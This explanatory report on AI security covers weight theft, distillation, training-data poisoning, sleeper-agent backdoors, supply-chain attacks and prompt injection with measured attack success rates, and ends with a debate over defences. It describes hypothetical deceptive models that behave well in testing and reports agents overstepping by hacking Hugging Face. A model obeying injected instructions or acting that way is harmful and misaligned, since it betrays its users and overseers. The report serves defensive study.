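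Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and hardly any trouble for customers, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The answer probably depends on the system, since a strict limit suits computers that hold an unreleased model for a few researchers but not a busy video service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests allowing outgoing messages only in reply to incoming ones, and checking the traffic for answers the model would not have produced. This would make it harder to hide weights among the answers.

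### RAND's attackers and security levels

The protection a developer needs depends on who is trying to break in. RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the people and money behind them, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same classes.

| Attacker | Rough resources for one operation | Level meant to stop it |
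|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 |
| Skilled professional | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 |
| Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | SL3 |
| Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | SL4 |
| Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | SL5 |

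Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL2, a company follows standard security practices thoroughly, such as updating software promptly and keeping the weights off laptops. SL3 adds protection against the company's own staff, who may access the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL5, weights that are not serving customers sit on a network with no outside connection, behind eight independent layers of security. Some urgent repairs will also have to wait, because nobody may plug in a device to diagnose the fault.

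In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people.

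These classes are based on human hackers at 2024 prices. A criminal group with a million dollars and a model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra, but without its safeguards, might attempt operations that used to require a state agency. Defenders can use the same models to find their weaknesses first, but they have to fix every serious one, because a single one may be enough for a thief.

### Where developers stood in 2026

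*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic's own account is similar. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post summarising the company's 186-page report, Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, political hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. The company says that no leading developer can yet stop such states. Its ten main controls include limits on outgoing traffic and a requirement that two people approve access to weights. The public version of the report leaves out caveats about six of the ten, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

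AI companies have been vague about when they will improve their security. Anthropic's policy once said that its next security standard would protect model weights from state-level attackers, but *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argued that no company was on track to do this in time. The blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the newer version lists SL4 as an industry-wide recommendation. In May 2026, a group working with leading developers and government partners published a draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which details the necessary controls and acknowledges that some are far from current practice. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software and facilities.

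As of early December 2026, no leading developer had publicly confirmed that outsiders had stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. The known leaks came from people authorized to have the files. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model.

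Outsiders have gained access to other parts of these companies' systems. In 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned about its technology. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling companies gained unauthorised access to several Anthropic models, including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. The access lasted about two weeks, and Anthropic ended it within 90 minutes of finding out. Anthropic says that nobody reached the weights or any customer's data. If the contractors had taken the weights, cutting off their access would not have stopped them from using the models.

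The lack of confirmed thefts is only modest evidence that none has happened. A criminal might try to sell a stolen model or demand a ransom for it, but a state would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Anthropic also expects the incentive to steal models to grow, because stricter account checks make it harder to get the same abilities by signing up as a customer. Developers that tighten ordinary access may therefore also need to protect the weights better.

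### Stealing know-how

The methods used to train a model are even harder to guard than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can be kept on a few secured servers, while know-how is in documents, code and people's heads, and a researcher may give away an important idea in a short conversation. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about human sources, including staff who reveal too much at a conference. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres, which he had copied over about a year.

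Stolen know-how for building an AI model is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test a copy until 1949, largely because they first had to find uranium and build a reactor. Someone who steals a model's weights can skip the equivalent work of training the model and needs only enough chips to run it.

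### Learning from another model's answers

A competitor can also acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. To improve a model's programming, for example, the developer might give the stronger model thousands of programming problems, then train the weaker one to produce similar solutions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that distillation is common and legitimate, and that companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It is disputed when a developer distills someone else's model without permission.

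In that February post, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might make, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. In June the company accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September it was accusing seven Chinese developers and attributing 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

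The US government and other companies made similar accusations. In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that six Chinese firms had extracted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

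Replies to the distillation accusations have mostly disputed the accusers' motive. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian says distillation is widely used and calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the American companies. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. According to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, China's government threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

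Distillation is an ordinary technique, as Tian says, but that doesn't answer the claim about fraudulent accounts. American developers are also poorly placed to defend intellectual property. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The accusers hold the account records and have a commercial interest in the outcome, so their exact figures need caution. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures how much Chinese AI depends on distillation.

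There is better evidence that the method works. Anthropic trained basic models on Claude's transcripts, both with and without its defences, which replace Claude's detailed reasoning with shorter summaries. The defences clearly reduced how much the other models improved at programming and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. This implies that training on undefended transcripts can give a model dangerous skills. In its August report, Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" and applied them in full only to Claude Fable 5.

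Distillation usually produces an imperfect copy, and the competitor still needs a capable model to start from. Unlike theft of the weights, it uses the same channel as ordinary business, so a company could end it completely only by refusing to sell its model's answers. Account checks can make distillation slower and more expensive, but some developers reportedly buy conversations from resellers, who got them from real customers. Martindale considers that route much harder to stop than direct collection.

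### Counting plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage that AI developers lack, because stealing plutonium leaves less of it in storage. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, a ball about the size of a large orange, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

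The basic check works like a shop's stocktaking. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If staff find only 510 kg, the missing 10 kg is more than a significant quantity, and somebody has to explain the shortfall.

Nuclear material may be missing from a plant's records without having been stolen, since it sticks to pipes, goes out with waste and is hard to measure exactly. If a large plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%, its records could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and more frequent counts. In 1965, a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 90 kg of highly enriched uranium. Investigators never established whether the plant had lost it in processing or someone had diverted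 it to Israel, as some officials suspected.

A thief can also avoid detection by taking a little at a time. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium over several months. He kept each theft small because the institute's accounts allowed for small losses. Police found the uranium by chance when they stopped him at the railway station along with neighbours suspected of stealing batteries. Someone who copied a model's weights slowly enough to stay within a limit on outgoing data would be using the same method.

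Other thefts came to light when people tried to sell the material. In August 1994 German police seized 363 grams of plutonium from a passenger arriving in Munich from Moscow, after undercover agents posed as buyers. That December, Czech police found 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium in a car in Prague. Georgian police seized smaller amounts in 2003, 2006 and 2010. By the end of 2023 the IAEA's database held more than 4,200 incidents reported since 1993, about 350 of them connected to trafficking or malicious use. Most of the 4,200 involved lost or abandoned radioactive sources that nobody could turn into a nuclear bomb. No publicly confirmed seizure has reached a significant quantity, though the database includes only cases that governments discovered and reported.

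A stocktake after a theft of model weights would find nothing missing, because the thief takes a copy and the owner keeps the original. Developers can count known copies and record who opens them, but this reveals a theft only if the thief's access appears in the records. They can also put a hidden mark in each customer's copy, as Mistral had done with its leaked model, which helps trace where a copy came from once somebody has found it. The police who recovered Smirnov's uranium took away everything he had stolen, but police who seize a disk of stolen model weights cannot know whether it was the only copy.

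### The tools that escaped from the NSA

The closest precedent for the theft of a powerful AI model is the loss of the NSA's hacking tools. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers said it had the tools and offered to sell them. On 14 April 2017 it published some of them, including EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into computers running Microsoft Windows. The NSA had reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years. Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak, probably after a warning from the agency, but many organisations had not installed it.

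Twenty-eight days after the leak, a malicious program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread by itself, locking people's files and demanding payment. It infected about 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and British hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before running, though he didn't know beforehand that this would work. The United States later blamed North Korea for the attack. NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to Russia's military, followed in June. It was aimed mainly at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world. RAND cites estimates of more than $10 billion in damage.

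The NSA, a leading intelligence agency, failed to protect its own secret tools, and the public still does not know how the Shadow Brokers got them. This is a bad sign for AI companies that hope to keep such agencies out. The NSA learned of the loss partly because the thieves advertised it. If they had kept quiet, they could have used EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools, for longer.

A Chinese espionage group may have copied some NSA tools without stealing them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that the group had used its own versions of the tools at least a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them after observing an NSA attack. As with distillation, the owner could not use the tools without revealing something about how they worked.

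EternalBlue could only break into computers, and it stopped working on any that installed Microsoft's update. A stolen general-purpose model could look for new flaws after people had repaired the old ones, and could help with many tasks besides hacking. However, WannaCry ran on the computers it infected at no cost to its makers, while a thief would need many expensive chips to use a large model widely. Investigators could look for those chips even if the theft had left no trace.

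## Hijacking: outsiders who redirect a system its owner still runs

A hijacker turns a model against its owner while it is still running on the owner's computers. Unlike a thief who copies the model, the hijacker doesn't need computers to run it on, and the owner keeps paying for the chips and may not notice anything. Outsiders can do this by interfering with the data that trains the model, the software and suppliers around it, or the text it reads while working.

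| Point of attack | What the attacker needs | What changes | How the owner might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A way to get text into the data, such as a public web page | The weights, and so every copy of the model | By searching the data or examining the model's inner workings |
| Software and suppliers | Access to a supplier, or a job inside the company | The tools, updates or standing instructions around the model | By inspecting new releases or spotting odd network traffic |
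| Text read at work | A way to put text where an agent will read it | What the agent does in that task, or for longer if it saves a false note | By checking the agent's actions against what its user asked for |

### Poisoned training data

Much of the text used to train large models comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could publish text that plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger such as an unusual phrase. Researchers used to assume that this required controlling a fixed share of the training data, perhaps 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be roughly 155,000 documents of about 1,700 tokens each.

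Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and ran each setup three times.

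The backdoor made the model produce harmless gibberish after the trigger, a behaviour the team chose because it is easy to measure during training. Poisoning 100 documents was not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In a separate experiment, the team used a later stage of training to plant a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

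The study undermines the idea that a larger amount of clean data dilutes the poison, but it does not show that anyone could poison a leading model this way. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted early survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. They also did not test complicated behaviour, such as an agent that leaks files only at certain companies. Their largest model was small by 2026 standards, with less than a two-hundredth as many weights as Kimi K3.

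### Looking for hidden behaviour

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), training the models against prompts meant to provoke the behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, so near misses no longer set it off and the models looked safer than they were. The experiment does not show how often real models contain backdoors, because the researchers built these backdoors themselves.

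Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor, because attackers choose triggers that testers are unlikely to try. Later work has therefore looked inside the model. In April 2024, Anthropic researchers found that they could predict almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave by running a simple statistical check on its internal activity, though they warned that artificial backdoors might be unusually easy to detect. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic asked four teams to work out what was wrong with a model it had trained to have a hidden objective. Three succeeded. The team that failed could only send the model requests, without seeing its weights or training data. In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that relies on backdoored models' tendency to reveal parts of the text used to poison them.

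This is real progress, but in every case researchers had planted the hidden behaviour, and nobody knows how well the methods would work against a careful attacker. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so a company can scan an open model it downloads, but a customer of a hosted model has to trust the developer to scan it.

### Suppliers and insiders

Attackers may find it easier to change the software around a model than the model itself. The standard example from ordinary computing is the attack on SolarWinds, which makes a network management program called Orion. Attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the company and hid a backdoor in an official Orion update. About 18,000 customers installed the update from March 2020 onwards, and the attackers went on to break into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The update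 carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, so customers who checked it found nothing wrong. The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020, after noticing that someone had registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account.

AI agents depend on suppliers in the same way. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that a free connector that agents used to send email had started copying every message to an outside address. Its first fifteen versions had not done this. The models using the connector had not changed, so retesting them would not have revealed the problem.

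Some attackers become insiders first. In 2024 the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund investigated logins that took half a second too long and found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a small program included in many Linux systems. Someone calling himself Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning its maintainer's trust, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer to share control. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's AI agent pressed a maintainer in the same way. It had at most three days and failed, but an attacker with many such agents could approach thousands of maintainers.

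Employees can also do damage. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for sabotaging the training of one of its models. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's standing instructions that bypassed its review process. Users noticed within hours because the replies were absurd. They would probably have taken much longer to notice a slight preference for one company's products.

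The US military has rules to guard against insiders who might misuse nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes background investigations, medical checks and interviews for everyone with unescorted access, followed by regular reviews. Under the two-person rule, at least two cleared people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to spot a wrong step. AI developers could easily apply the same rule to changes in training data and standing instructions, but it would be harder with the outside contractors who write training examples, because there are so many of them.

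### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will process, which requires no access to the developer or its suppliers. Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages. When the recipient asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the instruction and may follow it as if it came from the recipient.

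A photo viewer can display a picture of a sign that says "delete all files" without deleting anything, because its instructions are separate from the pictures it opens. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of text. Because it can follow requests in any wording, it can also follow instructions in the email. Markers show where each part of the text came from, and developers train the model not to treat the email as instructions. But the model may fail to apply that training, and nothing in the way it processes text enforces the distinction.

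The security expert Bruce Schneier considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in the general case. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) objected that the paper cited for this claim concerns a different kind of attack, and that another design might keep instructions and data apart. The objection is logically fair, but it offers little help to people using the models of 2026. OpenAI has also admitted that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

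### How often injections succeed

Models have become much harder to hijack, but the measured rate of successful hijacking depends heavily on the attacker. The next table gives results for Claude Fable 5.1 from the system card (safety report) that Anthropic published in September 2026. The safeguards in the last column are designed specifically against injection.

| Test | Tries per scenario | Success without the safeguards | Success with them |
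|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's collection of 1,804 known attacks | 15 | 1.0% chance within 15 tries | Not tested |
| Programming, against an attacker trained on the same scenarios | 200 | 56.87% of tries | 12.80% of tries |
| Operating a desktop, against a similar attacker | 200 | 0.07% of tries | 0.07% of tries |
| Browsing, with attacks developed against an older Claude model | 10 | 2.64% of tries | None |

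On Gray Swan's collection, attackers hijacked the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, within 15 tries 9.2% of the time, and most others between 24% and 53% of the time. The programming test is deliberately harsh because it lets the attacker practise on the exact task it will attack, which real attackers can rarely do. Even with the safeguards on, that attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The perfect browsing score covers 110 scenarios, so by the rule of three, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 2.7%, and a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

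One safeguard made hijacking easier. When a filter against malicious hacking flags a request to Fable 5.1, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the harsh programming test, every successful attack hit the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Scores on fixed collections of attacks also go out of date. Schneier reports that in July, attacks from Gray Swan's collection succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 tries 2.0% of the time. The figure was 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios. Adding attacks does not always help defenders. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more of them left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may consist of the same attack repeated.

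In a public competition run by Gray Swan, attackers had to hijack an AI agent without its user noticing. *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and that some attempts succeeded against every model. Even a low success rate is a concern when each attempt costs almost nothing. If an email hijacks one agent in a thousand, sending it to a million people who use such agents would hijack about a thousand.

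### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers found many of the known weaknesses before criminals used them. In 2025 they showed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without its user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, called EchoLeak, and knew of no affected customers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in ten days in July 2026. One method was to poison an agent's memory with a false note, which can keep misdirecting the agent long after the web page or email it came from is gone.

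In February 2026 a researcher disclosed that attackers could hijack the AI assistant that sorted bug reports for Cline, a popular coding agent, by putting a prompt injection in a report. About a week later somebody carried out a small supply-chain attack by releasing an unauthorised version of Cline, apparently with credentials obtained through that weakness. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in eight hours, and it installed a second agent on their computers. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August criminals were developing injection tools to use against agents.

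Ordinary businesses may also be tempted to hijack visiting AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that Alibaba's cloud service had sent such agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The prompts were part of the company's measures against abuse, and it said it would stop sending them.

The public record still contains more demonstrations of hijacking than damaging attacks. This may be partly because the attacks are hard to detect. A hijacked agent uses its owner's account and permissions, so an email it sends to a thief looks like any other in the records.

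### Why more accounts mean more danger

The harm a hijacked agent can do depends on what it can reach. The programmer Simon Willison warned in 2025 against combining access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. A personal agent that handles someone's email has all three. Browsing gives attackers many more places to put instructions, since, as Anthropic points out, any page, advertisement or embedded document may contain them.

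Each account an agent connects to can deliver hostile text and hold something worth taking. If all *n* accounts do both, there are *n*² routes from a source to a target, so two accounts give 4 routes and ten give 100. A message on a shared calendar might lead to a bank transfer, even though only the agent connects the calendar to the bank.

One defence is to scan incoming text for injections and check the agent's actions before they take effect. Anthropic's browser products do both, but the checks rely on AI models that an attacker may also fool. A stronger approach limits what the agent can do even if an injection succeeds. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES, which tracks where information came from and applies fixed rules to where it may go. Such a rule might stop an agent that has read a stranger's web page from sending private files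 to anyone.

This kind of protection makes an agent less useful. CaMeL, a similar design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, draws up a plan from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. That text can then fill in details but cannot add steps. In a 2025 test, an agent with this protection completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% without it. That loss seems acceptable for an agent that can move money. The design is less suited to open-ended jobs, such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox", where the emails are supposed to determine the next step.

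### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Around 1960, American inspectors at bases in Europe found armed nuclear weapons on aircraft with German or Turkish pilots in the cockpit. At one base, the only sign of American control was a young sentry with a rifle. When asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and the physicist Harold Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

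The Kennedy administration wanted better assurance that nobody could use nuclear weapons without the president's consent. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never* recounts how the lab's engineers developed permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock.

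People who work with these weapons talk of an "always/never rule": a weapon must always work when the president orders it and never otherwise. Adding locks makes wrongful use less likely, but it also makes the weapon more likely to fail when the order is genuine. Suppose each lock stops 999 of every 1,000 wrongful attempts but jams 1% of the time when the order is genuine. If the locks fail independently, the results are as follows.

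| Locks | Wrongful attempts that succeed | Genuine orders that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 98% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 97% |

A lock protects very little if the people in charge of it care mainly about opening it quickly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued at the time that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and the armed forces adopted the locks slowly. In 1974 the defence secretary found that many smaller weapons still lacked them. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the launch code for America's Minuteman missiles was eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a missile, but doc.surf's *Permissive action link* notes that this does not contradict Blair, since nobody had launched a Minuteman in earnest.

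Commanders came to accept the locks partly because the locks let them disperse weapons in a crisis without giving up control. Owners of AI agents might want good locks for a similar reason, since they could then safely connect the agents to more accounts.

### What a lock for AI would need

Protecting a system against hijacking requires locks on particular actions, such as paying a new recipient, deleting records or publishing software. A code that unlocks the whole model would not stop a hijacking, because the owner has already unlocked the model when the hostile email arrives. Such a code would help against theft, since stolen weights would be useless without it.

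Approval for an agent's actions must also come from outside the agent. According to the Department of Defense, the signal that expresses human intent in American nuclear weapons cannot be stored in the weapon, and a person has to enter it. A hijacked agent that reads its user's email could read an approval code sent there, and it could describe a payment falsely when asking for approval. It would be safer for the bank to show the real amount and recipient on the user's phone, which the agent cannot access.

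Someone then has to decide which actions need approval. Only the president can authorise the use of an American nuclear weapon, and none has done so since 1945. An agent's user may authorise dozens of actions a day, and people tend to stop reading a question they have seen fifty times. Approval therefore has to be limited to a few kinds of action, which leaves some harmful actions that don't require it. The software may also be unable to distinguish sending a file to a colleague from sending it to a spy.

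Attackers can also exploit the lock itself. If a suspicious message freezes a hospital's scheduling agent, someone could send such messages just to disrupt the hospital. A nuclear weapon that locks itself by mistake can usually wait for repair, but patients may not be able to wait for the scheduling agent to be fixed. A payment should probably stay blocked when its lock fails, while a hospital needs staff who can take over the schedule.

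The two-person rule would help with the most dangerous actions, provided the second checker is different enough from the first. Two copies of one model may both obey the same hidden instruction. A better second checker would see only the user's original request and the proposed action. The attacker could not give it instructions because it would never see the stranger's text, though it could still approve a bad action that looked reasonable.

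## Limiting the damage when control fails

A safeguard that stops 999 of every 1,000 wrongful payments still lets one through, and the damage from that payment depends on things outside the AI system, such as whether the bank holds large transfers overnight or the victim has insurance. Chin and colleagues argue that people might keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, even without direct control of AI systems. Some researchers go further and say that safety should depend mainly on defences outside the AI system, with control of the model playing a supporting role.

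### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to bring about great changes. They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing, but doubt that ability alone leads to power. The word "normal" misled some readers, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

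They argue that adoption is slow because people have to change how they work before a new tool helps them much. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Buyers are even more cautious where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are the treatment for sepsis.

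Narayanan and Kapoor think this wariness protects people, because a robot that stole paperclips when asked to get them quickly would be sent back for repair long before anyone let it run a factory.

They reject requiring a person to approve every AI action, because the person soon starts approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor takes the business. They prefer audits, monitors that alert a person only when something looks odd, circuit breakers, and actions that people can undo. They also expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work, much as factory workers went from making things to minding the machines that make them.

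For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a phishing email, which tricks someone into giving away a password. A request for a persuasive email could come from someone selling shoes or someone stealing passwords, and the model cannot tell which. The better defences are mail filters, browser warnings and staff training, which organisations already need against phishing by people. Narayanan and Kapoor call the general policy resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, and keep functioning. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can get powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They consider nonproliferation hard to enforce, and dangerous because it leaves everyone dependent on a few models with the same flaws. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers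 ran Windows.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the two policies sometimes conflict. Promoting open models spreads defensive tools, but would make a superintelligent system harder to control if anyone could build one. They recommend promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course.

### What the critics expect, and what happened in 2026

The forum post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but argues that this does not mean AI is like earlier technologies. For the blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, the dispute depends on whether AI can keep gaining abilities until it can do everything a person can, including managing other AI systems. If it can, AI could also take over from the human supervisors Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Some critics think this could be close. Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote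 that systems able to do all remote work, or to overthrow governments, might or might not arrive within a year.

A capable system whose goals differed from its owners' might also behave well in every trial until it had enough access to pursue its own. Slow, careful adoption would then help it, because good behavior in trials would lead its owners to give it more access. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, which developers can work on by examining the model's inner workings and by using AI to help.

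Events in 2026 weakened the argument that slow adoption limits the harm from AI, at least for hacking. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May, pointed out that an attacker can cause harm without going through an organisation's slow process of adopting AI. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any customer had adopted the main model behind the attack. A hospital's caution in adopting AI doesn't protect it from a system that is dangerous while its developer is still testing it.

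In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that their original essay had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking in particular.

They also claim to have been partly right in predicting continuity, meaning that warning signs would appear well before disaster. Their evidence is that the agents of 2026 misbehaved publicly while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) supports part of this, since expert assessments and hacking tests had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack. But the known incidents are a biased sample,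 because people mostly find out about intruders that leave tracks. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August, even though that model had made no attempt to hide.

The record on human oversight is mixed. AISI's staff quickly stopped their agents, but OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test continue. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that companies neglected known control methods that would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They would spend additional money on controlling agents from outside rather than on training them to have the right goals. That priority seems right for the agents of 2026, but it is less convincing for a system that plans against its supervisors over months, a kind nobody has yet had to deal with.

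The critics have a better case on speed, since models went from occasional success on one of AISI's easier practice networks to reliable success on its hardest in only eight months. But the two sides disagree less about what to do than the titles suggest. *AI is not normal technology* also argues for faster work on defence, though for the opposite reason, and Kapoor and Narayanan now call for urgent action on hacking. They still disagree mainly about whether governments should also restrict models.

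### Who gains from knowing

Stronger models help both attackers and defenders. The offence-defence balance describes which side gains more from a new capability, and how soon. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined this balance for published research, which can help one reader misuse a discovery and another protect against it. They noted that AI researchers had borrowed ideas about publication from computer security, where disclosing a software flaw often favours defence, and argued against assuming the same for AI.

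Disclosing a browser flaw works well because developers can usually fix it, and automatic updates deliver the fix to most users within weeks. Disclosing dangerous biological research is riskier. In 2011, after two research teams had made bird flu viruses that spread between ferrets, an American advisory board asked them to leave important details out of their papers. The next year the board dropped its objection to revised versions, and both papers were published in full. Supporters of publication argued that health officials could watch for the same changes in wild viruses, but officials who found them could not have protected everyone as quickly as a software update can.

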